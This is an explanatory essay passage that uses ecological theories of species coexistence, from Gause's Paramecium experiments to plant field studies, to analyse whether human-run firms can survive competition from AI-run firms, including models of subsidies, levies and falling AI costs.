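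Chance also matters, because a positive growth rate when rare is an average, and a single newcomer may die before it reproduces. For two equal species in a large habitat, Badali and Zilman find that a lone invader succeeds with a probability of about one minus the overlap. At an overlap of 0.9, about nine in ten arrivals fail, even though the species can coexist. One failed attempt is therefore weak evidence against coexistence, and if arrivals continue, one eventually succeeds.

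*Backward bifurcations in spatial replicator models* (Freire, Gjini and Madec, 2026) shows that the test can fail for two species even when neither needs others of its own kind around to grow. In the model, the strength of competition varies from place to place and individuals move around. When growth is calculated over the whole landscape, one species grows when rare and the other shrinks, which in a uniform habitat would guarantee exclusion. For some patterns of variation and movement, however, the two can coexist stably if both are already abundant. The species that shrinks when rare can then persist once established, but if a disaster removed it, a few returning individuals could not rebuild the population.

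## Experiments and field studies with living species

Laboratory cultures are the easiest place to test the equations, because an experimenter can supply one food, hold the temperature steady and count the survivors. When two species compete in these cultures, one usually eliminates the other, although a second food or a second place to feed can allow both to survive. Forests, lakes and grasslands are harder to interpret because many similar species live together there, and ecologists have to work out whether niche differences maintain them all or whether some are disappearing too slowly to notice.

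### Competition in the laboratory

In *The Struggle for Existence*, Gause describes growing two species of Paramecium, single-celled organisms that eat bacteria. He put 20 Paramecium aurelia and 20 of the larger Paramecium caudatum in a tube with 5 cubic centimeters of salt solution and a measured dose of one kind of bacterium. Each day he stirred the tube, took out a tenth of the liquid, counted the animals in it and destroyed them. He then spun the tube in a centrifuge to sink the remaining animals, and replaced the old liquid with fresh solution and bacteria. The bacteria couldn't multiply in the solution, so the daily food supply was constant. He also grew each species alone in separate tubes.

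The first experiments lasted 25 days. Both populations grew until about the eighth day, when together they were eating all the food. P. caudatum then declined as P. aurelia took over its share of the food. In further experiments under these conditions, one species always displaced the other completely.

Gause repeated the experiment with less food and a less acidic solution. Grown alone, P. aurelia reached a total volume of 105 units and P. caudatum reached 64. Doubling the food roughly doubled both totals, which confirmed that food was the limiting resource. P. caudatum therefore needed 1.64 times as much food per unit of volume as P. aurelia (105/64). By the fifth day the mixed tubes held about 25 units of P. caudatum and 65 of P. aurelia, which together needed as much food as 106 units of P. aurelia. The two species had taken up the whole food supply, so from then on each could grow only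 at the other's expense.

If the two species affected each other only by eating the same food, these figures would give a niche overlap and a fitness ratio of 1, and the Lotka–Volterra model would predict that neither had an advantage. Gause's daily sampling gave the faster-growing species an advantage because it removed the same share of both populations, like the withdrawals from Hardin's savings bank. He estimated maximum growth rates of 1.12 a day for P. aurelia and 0.79 for P. caudatum. At those rates, P. aurelia could replace its daily losses with about 9 percent of the tube's capacity unused, while P. caudatum needed about 13 percent. Gause also attributed the displacement mainly to P. aurelia's faster growth.

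The choice of bacterium mattered too, because its waste products slowed the growth of P. caudatum. In later work without that bacterium, Gause and two colleagues found that P. caudatum grew faster but P. aurelia tolerated waste better. Either species could therefore have the advantage, depending on whether rapid feeding or resistance to waste was more important.

Gause also paired P. caudatum with a third species, P. bursaria, and both survived. According to *Gause and the Principle of Competitive Exclusion* (2017), P. caudatum dominated the upper part of the tube, where oxygen and bacteria were plentiful, while the lower oxygen level farther down favored P. bursaria. Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, a textbook illustration, emphasizes food, saying that P. caudatum ate mainly floating bacteria and P. bursaria ate mainly yeast. The two accounts are compatible, since yeast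 sinks in still liquid. A second food in the same small tube was enough to provide a stabilizing mechanism, because each species depleted mostly its own food.

The American ecologist Thomas Park found that which of two competing species wins can depend on climate and partly on chance. From the 1940s he kept two species of flour beetle, Tribolium castaneum and Tribolium confusum, together in containers of flour until one died out. T. castaneum won every time in a hot, moist climate, and T. confusum won every time in a cool, dry one. In the four other climates he tried, the usual winner prevailed in only about 70 to 90 percent of cultures, although they all began the same way. The beetles eat each other's eggs and pupae, so an early lead can decide the outcome, which is called a priority effect. Later researchers disputed whether these leads came from random births and deaths or from the genes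 of the few founding beetles.

A parasite also changed which species usually won. T. confusum won 66 of 74 contests with the parasite present, while T. castaneum won 12 of 18 without it. The parasite infected both species but harmed T. castaneum more, and the two still did not coexist. Weber State University lecture notes describe a case in which one of two species died out at 29.1 degrees and the other at 32.3 degrees. The result of a single contest, whether between beetles or firms, is therefore weak evidence about which type would win under other conditions, or even under the same ones.

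Competition experiments are more informative when the researcher predicts the outcome in advance, as David Tilman did with two species of diatom, algae that build shells from silica. He first grew each species alone to measure its nutrient needs, and found that Asterionella formosa could survive on less phosphate and Cyclotella meneghiniana on less silicate. In 76 long-term experiments, published in 1977, he then grew them together with the two nutrients in different proportions. Asterionella won where phosphate limited both species, and Cyclotella won where silicate did. They coexisted at intermediate proportions, where a different nutrient limited each species.

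In *The Ecological Consequences of Changes in Biodiversity*, Tilman (1999) calls this work the first experimental demonstration that theory could predict the outcome of interactions between species. Critics complain that believers in competitive exclusion can explain any result afterward. This work partly answers them, because Tilman identified the relevant difference between the species before they competed. His model also accounted for almost 75 percent of the variation in the two species' relative abundance along a natural gradient of silicate and phosphate in Lake Michigan.

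### Warblers and plankton

In the 1950s Robert MacArthur studied five species of warbler, small insect-eating birds that nest together in the spruce forests of the northeastern United States. The species are so similar that they looked like an exception to competitive exclusion. MacArthur divided the trees into 16 zones by height and distance from the trunk, and timed how long each species fed in each zone. Blackburnian warblers spent most of their time near the top, while myrtle warblers often fed near the bottom. The species also moved through the branches differently and nested at somewhat different times. Two of them did especially well during outbreaks of the spruce budworm, a caterpillar.

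The warblers became a standard example of resource partitioning, in which competitors use different resources, places or times. But MacArthur didn't remove one species to see whether the others spread into its zones, or measure whether each species' population grew when it was rare. Any two species differ in some way. His study found differences that could allow the five species to coexist, but it didn't show that those differences were large enough to do so.

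Niche differences among plankton were hard to see. The algae that drift in a lake need light, carbon dioxide and a few nutrients such as nitrogen and phosphorus. According to Tilman, most lakes contain many times more species of algae than limiting nutrients, a puzzle known as Hutchinson's paradox of the plankton.

Hutchinson proposed that the seasons change before any species can eliminate the others. Later explanations do not depend on seasonal change. Armstrong and McGehee's population cycles are one example. In 1999, Jef Huisman and Franz Weissing used a model to show that competition for three or more nutrients can cause irregular fluctuations in which more species survive than there are nutrients. Predators and viruses that attack the most common algae can also protect rare ones. Tilman's theory allows an unlimited number of species to coexist if nutrients arrive in different proportions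 in different places, although it works better for patchy soil than for well-mixed water.

Stevenson (2022), in *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem*, tested the seasonal explanation for coexistence in a computer simulation. Two species that differed only in how readily they reproduced ate the same food on a 50-by-50 grid. In a constant summer, the faster breeder always eliminated the slower one, after an average of 654 generations in one version and 1,223 in another. When summers alternated with winters, both could persist, because the slow breeders entered the winter with large reserves and the fast breeders recovered quickly afterward. The two species coexisted only within narrow ranges of season length and breeding rate.

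By 1999, theory offered so many possible explanations for how large numbers of species could coexist that Tilman considered the paradox solved, "but the mystery remains". Ecologists still didn't know how hundreds of plant species actually coexist on a hectare of rainforest or prairie.

### Removing niche differences from a plant community

Neutral theory, which Stephen Hubbell set out in a 2001 book, raised the possibility that niche differences do not explain coexistence at all. It treats all competing species as equal in fitness and in their effects on one another. Their numbers drift at random, and diversity persists because new species arise as fast as old ones disappear. Adler and colleagues point out that neutral and niche models can predict very similar numbers of common and rare species, so ecologists cannot use a census to tell which model is right. They also note that by 2007 ecologists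 had documented many niche differences, but few studies had measured how much diversity those differences maintained.

In UC Santa Barbara's *Scientists Demonstrate Importance of Niche Differences in Biodiversity*, Jonathan Levine, one of Adler's coauthors, compares the niche and neutral explanations of coexistence to markets. He likens species with different niches to products for customers with different tastes or incomes, and neutral species to airlines that offer the same route at the same price and are too evenly matched for any to outcompete the others.

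Levine and Janneke HilleRisLambers published a field test of the two explanations in 2009. They used ten species of annual plants that grow on rocky outcrops in northern Santa Barbara County, California. The species' roots range from 50 to 169 centimeters deep, and the date by which they have shed half their seeds ranges from mid-April to late August. But all ten are small and sprout in the same season, so it was plausible that they were nearly equivalent.

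The researchers could not make ten species identical, so they removed the effect of niche differences on population growth. They measured how many seeds of each species germinated, how many survived ungerminated in the soil and how many new seeds each plant produced. They used these figures to calculate how fast each species' population would grow if the species limited its competitors exactly as much as it limited itself. In Chesson's terms, they set niche overlap to 1 and left the fitness differences in place.

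They then compared two sets of ten plots. Every plot began with 15 grams of seed per square meter, divided equally by weight among the ten species. In the control plots, the researchers collected all the seeds, added an allowance for those surviving in the soil, scaled the mixture back to 15 grams and sowed it in a new plot alongside. In the other set, they sowed each species in proportion to its calculated growth. A species with four times the calculated growth of another therefore quadrupled relative to the other that year, however common it already was.

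After two generations, diversity was more than 50 percent higher in the control plots, measured by the Shannon index, which rises with the number of species and with how evenly individuals are divided among them. The gap of 0.67 is equivalent to having nearly twice as many equally common species. The researchers also simulated ten identical species 100,000 times and found that the probability of a gap that large arising by chance was less than one in 10,000.

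The species' calculated growth rates differed by several orders of magnitude, whereas neutral theory assumes they are equal. Without niche differences, one species of sage would make up 99.9 percent of the community after 15 years, or after 29 years by an alternative calculation. Diversity also fell in the control plots, by more than chance could explain, so niche differences slowed the dominant species but did not make the ten species equally successful.

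In the second set of plots, the researchers used a formula to choose the proportions in which to sow the plants, so the plants did not drive out their neighbors by themselves. If the formula exaggerated the differences in fitness, it also exaggerated the loss of diversity. Levine and HilleRisLambers compared eight formulas and used the one that best described how crowding reduced seed production. In Pacific Standard's *A Question of Biodiversity*, Levine estimates that about 10 percent of his colleagues still did not believe the result, and says that eliminating every niche difference mathematically seemed "a little bit too good to be true" even to some theorists.

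The researchers also ran a test that did not rely on that calculation, sowing species at different relative abundances and measuring their growth. Species had higher population growth rates when they were rarer, which stabilizing mechanisms should cause and neutral theory does not predict. Together, the two results are the closest ecologists have come to a direct test of stabilization in the field. They do not show which niche differences were responsible, because the calculation removed all of them at once. Levine suggests rooting depth as one candidate, because a common deep-rooted plant would use up the deep water and leave shallow-rooted plants at an advantage.

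Two growing seasons are too short to show that all ten species would persist. Hille Ris Lambers and Levine (2013), in *Niche differences and fitness differences drive competitive coexistence and exclusion*, used three years of data and found that two or three species were clearly dominant. About six of the ten depended on niche differences to coexist, and their numbers fell steeply when the researchers removed the benefit of those differences. The dominant species were excluding some of the others even with niche differences in place. Niche differences therefore protected most of the weaker competitors but not all, as expected from Chesson's inequality.

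### Evidence from other plant communities

Niche differences also maintain diversity in a sagebrush steppe, a dry shrubland, according to *Coexistence of perennial plants*. In the study's model, which was based on field data, every species' population grew when it was rare if niche differences were included. Without them, the best competitor eventually eliminated all the others. Niche differences that did not depend on changing conditions contributed more to coexistence than variation over time did, and they acted mainly by helping new plants become established.

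Exclusion in this model took 300 to 400 years, compared with 15 to 29 years for the California annuals. The steppe species were close to equal in fitness, so their niche differences were much stronger than coexistence required. Even without these differences, an ecologist who watched the steppe for 30 years would have seen every species survive. Long coexistence is therefore poor evidence of stability unless someone also measures how each species grows when rare. Similarly, if human-run and AI-run firms both survived in a market for a decade, that alone would not show that their coexistence was stable.

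In *The dimensionality of plant–plant competition*, Stouffer, Godoy and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many separate niche differences a community contains. They analyzed 12 groups of three to ten plant species from deserts, grasslands, forests and other habitats. For each group, they took the table of every species' effects on every other and looked for the smallest number of underlying factors, or niche dimensions, that could reproduce at least 95 percent of its variation. Two species that deplete the same resource and suffer when it is scarce would lie along one dimension.

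Three or fewer dimensions were enough to describe competition in every case, and the first alone explained 86.7 percent of the variation on average. In a Spanish grassland with ten species, two dimensions were enough in wet plots and three in dry ones. If those dimensions described competition completely, at most two or three of the ten species could coexist in a constant environment. Most species in these groups seem to form a hierarchy, in which strong competitors harm others a great deal and suffer little in return.

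The remaining 5 percent may still matter, because a method that looks for the largest patterns can miss the tiny niche differences that are enough for nearly equal competitors to coexist. Stouffer and colleagues treat the number of dimensions as a guide to how hard coexistence will be, not as a strict limit. They also found that changing the local environment, such as the amount of water or shade, rearranged the plants' competitive roles and increased the number of dimensions. This fits older evidence from beetles and diatoms, in which changing the climate or nutrients changed which species won. A landscape with several such environments can support more species than any one of them.

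Evidence for stabilizing mechanisms is now much stronger than it was in 2007, when Adler and colleagues noted how few studies had measured their importance. Stouffer and colleagues describe the support for niche differences as strong. But most of the detailed measurements come from small groups of plants, often annuals, because researchers can count their seeds and follow a whole generation in one year. Researchers know much less about long-lived trees or animals that move over large areas.

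### Closed cultures and fixed traits

Gause added no new individuals to his competition tubes, so a species that died out could not return. His predator experiments show the effect of adding them. In a closed culture without hiding places, the predator Didinium nasutum ate every P. caudatum and then starved. When Gause added one predator and one prey every third day, the two populations rose and fell repeatedly instead of disappearing for good.

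Most natural communities are open in this way. A plant that cannot maintain itself in a meadow may remain there only because seeds keep blowing in from elsewhere. Markets are usually open too. If people keep opening human-run cafés, a town will always have some, even if each one loses money and closes within two years. These cafés would disappear if people stopped opening new ones, so their presence would not show that human-run cafés can survive competition from AI-run ones.

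The organisms in these experiments also had little opportunity to change how they lived. Gause used pure lines, in which all the animals descend from the same ancestor, and Levine and HilleRisLambers followed their plants for two generations. Unlike a beetle that is losing to its competitor, a firm can change its product, copy its rival or buy the same software within months. Such changes could create a niche difference between two firms or remove an existing one.

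## Economic counterparts in product markets

Part of the economic theory of which firms survive competition uses the same mathematics as ecological theory. A firm's break-even price corresponds to R*, and buyers' willingness to switch between two products corresponds to niche overlap. Other conditions for coexistence apply less well to firms, because firms have fixed costs, savings and managers who plan ahead.

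### The break-even price

A firm's break-even price is the lowest price at which its sales cover its costs. Suppose many bakeries sell identical bread and anyone can open or close a bakery freely. If AI-run bakeries break even at $3 a loaf and human-run ones at $4, AI-run bakeries keep opening as long as bread sells for more than $3. Their extra output pushes the price down to $3, and at that price every human-run bakery loses money. In the same way, the species with the lower R* leaves too little food for its competitor to survive.

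*Competition Among Companies* (Kuperman and Wio, 2018) models firms that draw on a single source of wealth. Each firm gains in proportion to the wealth available and has steady losses. In the simplest version, the firm that can break even on the least wealth eliminates the others. The paper then adds a term that slows a firm's growth as it gets larger, which might happen if its branches compete with each other. In one set of simulations, four firms with gain-to-loss ratios of 5, 2.5, 1.5 and 1 could all survive if this term had suitable values.

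That result is less reassuring for human-run firms than it looks, because the term limits the growth of each firm, not the combined growth of all firms of the same type. If each AI-run chain stops growing at 50 stores but anyone can start another, AI-run chains together can still fill the market.

*A Resource-Based Theory of Market Structure and Organizational Form* (van Witteloostuijn and Boone, 2006) explains that even a monopolist has to charge a break-even price if equally efficient newcomers can enter and leave at no cost. The break-even price is therefore a close counterpart to R* where buyers care only about price and entry is cheap. The analogy is looser where large firms have lower costs per unit, because a firm's break-even price then falls as it grows. Whichever type of firm establishes itself first may then keep the other out, as in a priority effect.

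Early growth can be a poor guide to which firms last in markets too, as the economist Paul Geroski explains in *Exploring the Niche Overlaps Between Organizational Ecology and Industrial Economics* (2000). Quick, opportunistic firms do well in a new market while nobody knows what customers want. Later, firms that invest heavily enter, enlarge the market and drive out many of the early firms.

### Substitutes and profit margins

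Economists measure how closely two products compete by how much the sales of one rise when the price of the other goes up. A standard model of two competing products, which Zanchettin (2003), in *Differentiated duopoly with asymmetric costs*, analyzes, represents this with a single number, γ. If human-run firms sell a quantity q_H and AI-run firms sell q_A, the price of the human-run firms' product is

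a − q_H − γq_A,

and the price of the AI-run firms' product is a − q_A − γq_H. Here a is the most that any buyer would pay for the first unit. When γ is 0, the products do not compete, and when it is 1, buyers treat them as identical.

The step from here to ecology is short. Let c_H and c_A be the two types' costs per unit, and suppose that each type expands when its price exceeds its cost and contracts when its price is lower. Human-run output then grows at a rate proportional to m_H − q_H − γq_A, where m_H = a − c_H is the margin on the first unit sold. This is the Lotka–Volterra model with quantities of goods in place of numbers of animals. Chesson's formulas give a niche overlap of exactly γ and a fitness ratio of m_H/m_A, so both types persist if

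γ < m_H/m_A < 1/γ.

In this model, both counterparts are exact, but the fitness ratio is a ratio of margins, not costs. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20 for the first unit, and a unit costs $5 for AI-run firms and $11 for human-run ones. The margins are $15 and $9, and their ratio is 0.6. If the buyer would pay up to $50, the same costs would give margins of $45 and $39 and a ratio of 0.87. A given cost gap therefore does less harm to human-run firms when buyers value the product highly.

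The inequality assumes that there are enough firms of each type for prices to fall to cost. Zanchettin works out what happens with only one firm of each type:

| How firms compete | Condition for the human-run type to survive | Highest γ it can tolerate at a margin ratio of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Many firms, prices fall to cost | m_H/m_A > γ | 0.60 |
| One firm of each type, each sets its price | m_H/m_A > γ/(2 − γ²) | 0.81 |
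| One firm of each type, each sets its output | m_H/m_A > γ/2 | 1 (identical products) |

A higher-cost firm survives more easily against one rival than against two because a lone rival limits its output to keep the price up. If products are identical and firms choose how much to produce, a lone AI-run firm would charge $12.50, so a human-run firm with costs of $11 per unit could enter. Two AI-run firms would bring the price down to $10, and the human-run firm could no longer cover its costs.

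Quality matters as well as cost. The published version of the paper, *Differentiated Duopoly with Asymmetric Costs* (Zanchettin, 2006), lets the two products differ in quality. Van Witteloostuijn and Boone distinguish differences in taste from differences in quality. Differences in taste, such as preferences for different ice cream flavors, reduce niche overlap. A difference in quality mainly changes the fitness ratio, because everyone would choose the better product at the same price. But if some buyers will pay for quality and others won't, a cheap product and a good one can both survive, so quality can also create a niche.

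A niche has to contain enough customers. *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (Cui, Marsland and Mehta, 2024) gives the general form of the conditions that let two plants share nitrogen and phosphorus. For restaurants, the two resources might be spending by diners who want speed and spending by diners who want attention. The town would have to supply both kinds of diner in suitable proportions, and each type of restaurant would have to draw relatively more of its sales from the diners its growth most depends on. A few people who like human waiters are not enough if nearly everyone wants speed, or if the AI-run restaurants attract those few people too.

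### Re-entry by a small producer

For firms, growth when rare means that a small human-run producer can enter a market full of AI-run firms and make a profit. Geroski's formula for the number of firms a market can support shows why this counterpart is only loose. If customers spend S in total, firms keep a share θ of each sale after the costs that vary with output, and each firm has fixed costs of f, then the market supports

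N* = θS/f firms.

Suppose the customers who insist on dealing with people spend $3 million a year, θ is 20 percent, and each firm has fixed costs of $150,000. The market then supports four human-run firms. If those customers spend only $600,000, the formula gives 0.8, and no human-run firm can survive even though some customers want one. The Lotka–Volterra model does not capture this because it allows populations to be arbitrarily small. Geroski notes that large economies of scale raise the minimum a firm needs to serve, while varied tastes and low economies of scale let small specialists survive.

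Rarity can also be a handicap in itself, as it is for animals that cannot find mates in small groups. A new kind of organization grows slowly at first because customers, suppliers and regulators are unfamiliar with it. Each pioneer makes the next one's task easier, a process sociologists call legitimation. AI-run firms face this unfamiliarity now. Human-run firms could face it later if lenders and suppliers designed their systems for AI agents and came to find human managers slow or unusual.

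Old firms may also survive where no new one could start. A human-run printer that has already paid for its presses needs to cover only its running costs, while a newcomer has to buy presses. If the old printers close one by one and nobody can profitably replace them, this type of firm is disappearing, even if the survivors look healthy. To apply the test to firms, researchers therefore need to know what a new entrant would earn.

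### Reserves and selective enemies

A firm with savings can survive a bad year, much as adult trees survive a year in which their seedlings fail. Suppose human-run firms expand by 30 percent in good years. If reserves limit their losses in bad years to 10 percent, they grow by 17 percent over one good and one bad year. If they have no reserves and shrink by 40 percent in bad years, they end the same two years 22 percent smaller.

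Reserves alone do not produce a storage effect, though, because the two types also need different good years. Human-run firms might do well when new laws or sudden changes in taste cause AI systems to make mistakes, and badly when conditions are steady. If both types prosper in booms and suffer in recessions, reserves only postpone the weaker type's exit. Firms also differ from trees because each bad year uses up some of their reserves. A firm with savings for three bad years closes in the fourth, whereas the forest in the storage-effect example loses a tenth of its trees each year however long the bad run lasts. The analogy is loose, and supporting it would require evidence about how the two types respond to the same events.

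Selective enemies protect rare species because each enemy becomes more common as its victim does. Ordinary competition between firms has no such mechanism, so something outside the market would have to supply it. Competition law is the obvious candidate, but it usually concerns the power of a single firm, and a thousand small AI-run firms could hold 95 percent of a market without any of them being dominant. Breaking up a large AI-run firm could even eliminate its human-run rivals. In the example with identical products, splitting one AI-run firm into two that choose their outputs independently lowers the price from $12.50 to $10, which is below the $11 the human-run firm needs.

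Rules that apply equally to everyone can favor large firms. If new paperwork cost every firm $50,000 a year, fixed costs in the earlier example would rise from $150,000 to $200,000, and the $3 million market would support three human-run firms instead of four. A burden protects the rare type only if it grows with the combined size of the common type. Crime could conceivably be such a burden if most AI-run firms used the same model, because thieves who learned to deceive it would have more to gain as those firms spread, and human-run firms would not be affected.

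### Prices and strategy

Ecosystems can be modeled as having something like prices, which partly answers the objection that the resemblance between the equations is superficial because animals neither set prices nor plan. In *Ecological Transfers in Non-Human Communities Parallel Economic Markets in a General Equilibrium*, Tschirhart (2003) gives this role to the energy that predators spend on catching food. No individual controls this amount, but the choices of all the predators and prey together determine it. The important difference is that trade is voluntary, whereas a rabbit does not agree to feed a fox. Customers can therefore create a niche by refusing to buy from one type of firm, a choice the bacteria in Gause's tubes did not have.

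Geroski examines the wider objection by comparing industrial economics with organizational ecology, a branch of sociology that studies how populations of organizations grow and shrink. Organizational ecologists usually count organizations and treat crowding as a cause of closures. Geroski accepts the parallel if firms compete by choosing how much to produce, because each additional firm then lowers the price. He also describes competition between two populations of firms with equations like those of Lotka and Volterra.

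He argues that the parallel fails when firms compete on price, because two firms can be enough to push the price down to cost. It also fails when firms that have not yet entered the market influence the ones already there, since a species with no members has no effect on the others in the Lotka–Volterra model. In Zanchettin's model, for example, with the earlier costs of $5 and $11 and a γ of 0.9, the human-run firm sells nothing if the two firms compete on price, but it still affects what the AI-run firm charges. The AI-run firm sets a price of $10 instead of the $12.50 it would charge if the human-run firm could never return, because any price above $10 would bring that firm back.

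Measuring populations by revenue instead of the number of firms solves part of the problem, but it doesn't account for strategy. Geroski points out that managers respond to crowding before it happens, by building factories early or starting price wars. Firms also merge, while birds, he notes, do not combine to make "a bigger and better bird". An AI-run company could buy its human-run rivals and make them AI-run too.

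These differences are a bigger problem for the equations for growth over time than for the test of coexistence. A researcher can still ask whether a rare human-run firm would make a profit, as long as the calculation uses prices as they would be after the AI-run firms respond to its entry. Using the prices before entry could overstate or understate that profit.

Firms can also create niches through strategy. Geroski sees competitive exclusion behind business schools' advice that new firms find something distinctive and avoid head-on competition. When two firms have equal costs, both gain from making their products more different. But Zanchettin finds that when one firm has lower costs and the products are already close substitutes, that firm may earn more by making its product even more like its rival's. An AI-run firm in that position would have a reason to imitate whatever made the human-run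 firm distinctive.

Economists tend to assume that firms adapt, while organizational ecologists assume that firms are rigid and that new ones replace old ones. Geroski suspects that how easily firms change depends on the market's age. Young firms experiment, but they become harder to change once they have invested in factories, brands and routines. The ecological equations may therefore fit mature markets better than new ones, and AI-run firms are only beginning to enter most markets.

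### A worked example

Let H stand for human-run firms, A for AI-run firms, and αᵢⱼ for the effect of type j on type i. Each type would reach a size of 1 if it had the market to itself, so α_HH = α_AA = 1. Suppose human-run firms have little effect on AI-run firms (α_AH = 0.3), while AI-run firms affect human-run firms almost as strongly as they affect each other (α_HA = 0.9). These invented numbers show how a small change can decide whether human-run firms survive and how two policies would affect the result.

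| Case | α_HH | α_HA | α_AH | α_AA | ρ | κ_H/κ_A | Size of H | Size of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.520 | 0.577 | 0.137 | 0.959 |
| Stronger competition from A | 1 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.574 | 0.522 | 0 | 1 |
| The same, with flat support for H | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.574 | 0.580 | 0.017 | 0.995 |
| The same, with a levy on A's size | 1 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.524 | 0.572 | 0.115 | 0.805 |

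At the starting point, both types persist, but human-run firms hold only 12.5 percent of the total. Stable coexistence can therefore leave one competitor with a small share. When α_HA rises to 1.1, the fitness ratio falls below the niche overlap and human-run firms disappear.

Flat support multiplies both competition coefficients acting on human-run firms by 0.9. In the earlier pricing model, a subsidy of $1 a unit would do this by raising their margin from $9 to $10. The two factors of 0.9 cancel out, leaving the overlap unchanged, so the support is purely equalizing. It barely saves human-run firms from exclusion, and they end up with 1.6 percent of the total.

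The levy makes each expansion by AI-run firms more costly for them, which raises α_AA to 1.2. It restores the human-run share to 12.5 percent, but the market is 8 percent smaller than it would be with only AI-run firms. The levy changes both ρ and κ_H/κ_A, as many real changes do, so it is neither purely stabilizing nor purely equalizing.

The levy did better here partly because it was stronger. Flat support with a multiplier of 0.83 would have left human-run firms at a size of about 0.15, larger than under the levy. The two policies differ more fundamentally when niches overlap completely. Suppose α_HH and α_HA are both 1.1, while α_AH and α_AA are both 1. Flat support then cannot keep both types, because human-run firms disappear if it is too weak and AI-run firms disappear if it is too strong. A levy that raises α_AA to 1.2 lets both persist at equal sizes.

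A policy's classification depends on whether its benefit to human-run firms increases as they become rarer:

| Policy | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy on each unit that human-run firms sell | Equalizing | A firm receives the same amount per unit whether its type is rare or common |
| Fixed tax on each unit that AI-run firms sell | Equalizing | The tax per unit does not depend on how common AI-run firms are |
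| Fixed fund shared among human-run firms | Stabilizing | Each firm receives more when there are fewer of them |
| Fixed amount of public contracts reserved for human-run firms | Stabilizing | AI-run firms cannot take these customers |
| Reliable labels that identify human-run firms | Mainly stabilizing | Customers who care can avoid the other type |
| Levy that rises with AI-run firms' combined size | Both | It limits AI-run firms most when they are common and narrows their advantage |

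The fixed fund protects even human-run firms that would otherwise lose money, but those firms would last only as long as someone funded them. In the equations, the fund has the same effect as a steady stream of newcomers, such as seeds blowing into a meadow.

### When AI keeps getting cheaper

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research at the institute Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score with AI falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could correctly answer 75 percent of the questions on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The decline is fastest, at 75-fold a year, when models first reach a given score, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

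An equalizing measure has to keep up with any advantage that these falling costs create. In the worked example, flat support rescues human-run firms only if its multiplier is below 1/α_HA. If α_HA began at 1.1 and doubled every year, the multiplier would have to be below 0.45 after one year, 0.23 after two and 0.001 after ten. The support would have to keep growing, whereas a single stabilizing measure could in principle be enough if it kept α_HA below α_AA permanently. The levy in the example fails once α_HA exceeds 1.2, so legislators would have to keep raising it too.

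The subsidy per unit does have a limit in dollars. Suppose human-run and AI-run firms both start with costs of $10 a unit for the same product, and the AI-run firms' costs fall 13-fold every year. To match the AI-run firms' price, human-run firms need a subsidy of $9.23 a unit after one year and $9.94 after two. The subsidy never exceeds $10, but after two years the government is paying nearly the whole cost of everything human-run firms produce. The total bill also grows if lower prices lead people to buy more.

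Few firms would see their costs fall so far, because AI is only one of their expenses. If an AI-run shop spends $2 on AI and $8 on rent, goods and deliveries for each sale, a 13-fold yearly fall in the price of AI would cut its total cost from $10 to $8.15 after one year and $8.01 after two. In the pricing model, some human-run firms could survive even if AI-run firms' whole cost fell to zero. With a highest price of $20 and a human-run cost of $11, the margin ratio would fall from 0.6 to 0.45 and no further, so human-run firms could survive without support if γ were below 0.45. The ratio could fall below that limit if AI-run firms sold better products. If buyers came to value those products at up to $40, it would drop to 0.23.

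The 13-fold estimate is also only a rough guide to business costs, including the cost of an AI manager. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but only 3.23-fold on another. A reader named Mira, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, argues that finished work also requires retries, checking and someone to approve the result, and expects those costs to fall much more slowly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of six models tested on the institute's own work tasks in November 2026 met its standard for an employee, including the two most capable on its general index.

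If AI-run firms cannot enter a niche, the number of human-run firms it supports does not depend on any of these costs. Geroski's formula does not include them, so the $3 million market supports four human-run firms however little AI costs. But as their costs fall, AI-run firms have more to gain from entering the niche by passing for human-run. If customers pay $11 for something they believe a human-run firm made, an AI-run firm that deceives them earns $6 a unit when its costs are $5 and nearly $11 when its costs are close to zero.

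Customers may not notice whether people or AI run a company. Epoch AI found that American adults correctly identified AI-generated images about 71 percent of the time for early Midjourney models, but only 54 percent of the time for models released since 2025, which is close to guessing. Recognizing who runs a company is probably harder. A niche for human-run firms would therefore need inspections or records that customers could trust. Even then, the niche would shrink as the price gap widened if customers who would pay twice the AI price for human management would not pay a hundred times as much.

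Human-run firms could also destroy their own niche. *On the sympatric evolution and evolutionary stability of coexistence by relative nonlinearity* (2013), a study of evolving species, argues that selection will not necessarily favor the traits that create a mechanism just because that mechanism can stabilize coexistence. Similarly, the niche for human-run firms lasts only if most of them keep people in charge, but each owner can increase profits by secretly handing the decisions to AI and still charging the human-run price.

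## Competition for energy, land and other shared inputs

A human-run firm with loyal customers still has to buy electricity, rent premises and hire staff, and AI-run firms may bid for the same things. These shared inputs can be limiting factors for both kinds of firm, even if they never compete for a customer. In the earlier example, customers who insisted on dealing with people spent $3 million a year and supported four human-run firms, each with fixed costs of $150,000. If higher rents and power prices raised each firm's fixed costs to $350,000, the same customers would support only one firm, and at $650,000 they would support none.

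### Different products, same electricity

Suppose human-run potteries and AI-run software firms share no customers. A pottery needs one unit of electricity for each unit of output, and a software firm needs two. The price of each product falls by $1 with every unit sold, and the price of electricity rises by $1 with every unit used. Before anyone has used any electricity, the first unit of output earns a pottery $9 and a software firm $15.

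When there are no potteries, software firms expand to an output of 3, which raises the price of electricity by $6. A new pottery would still earn $3 on its first unit, so both types persist. But if the software becomes more valuable and its starting margin doubles to $30, software firms expand to an output of 6 and raise the price of electricity by $12. Every pottery then loses money, although the software firms have taken none of their customers. The niche overlap, ρ, is 0.63, even though buyers do not treat the two products as substitutes.

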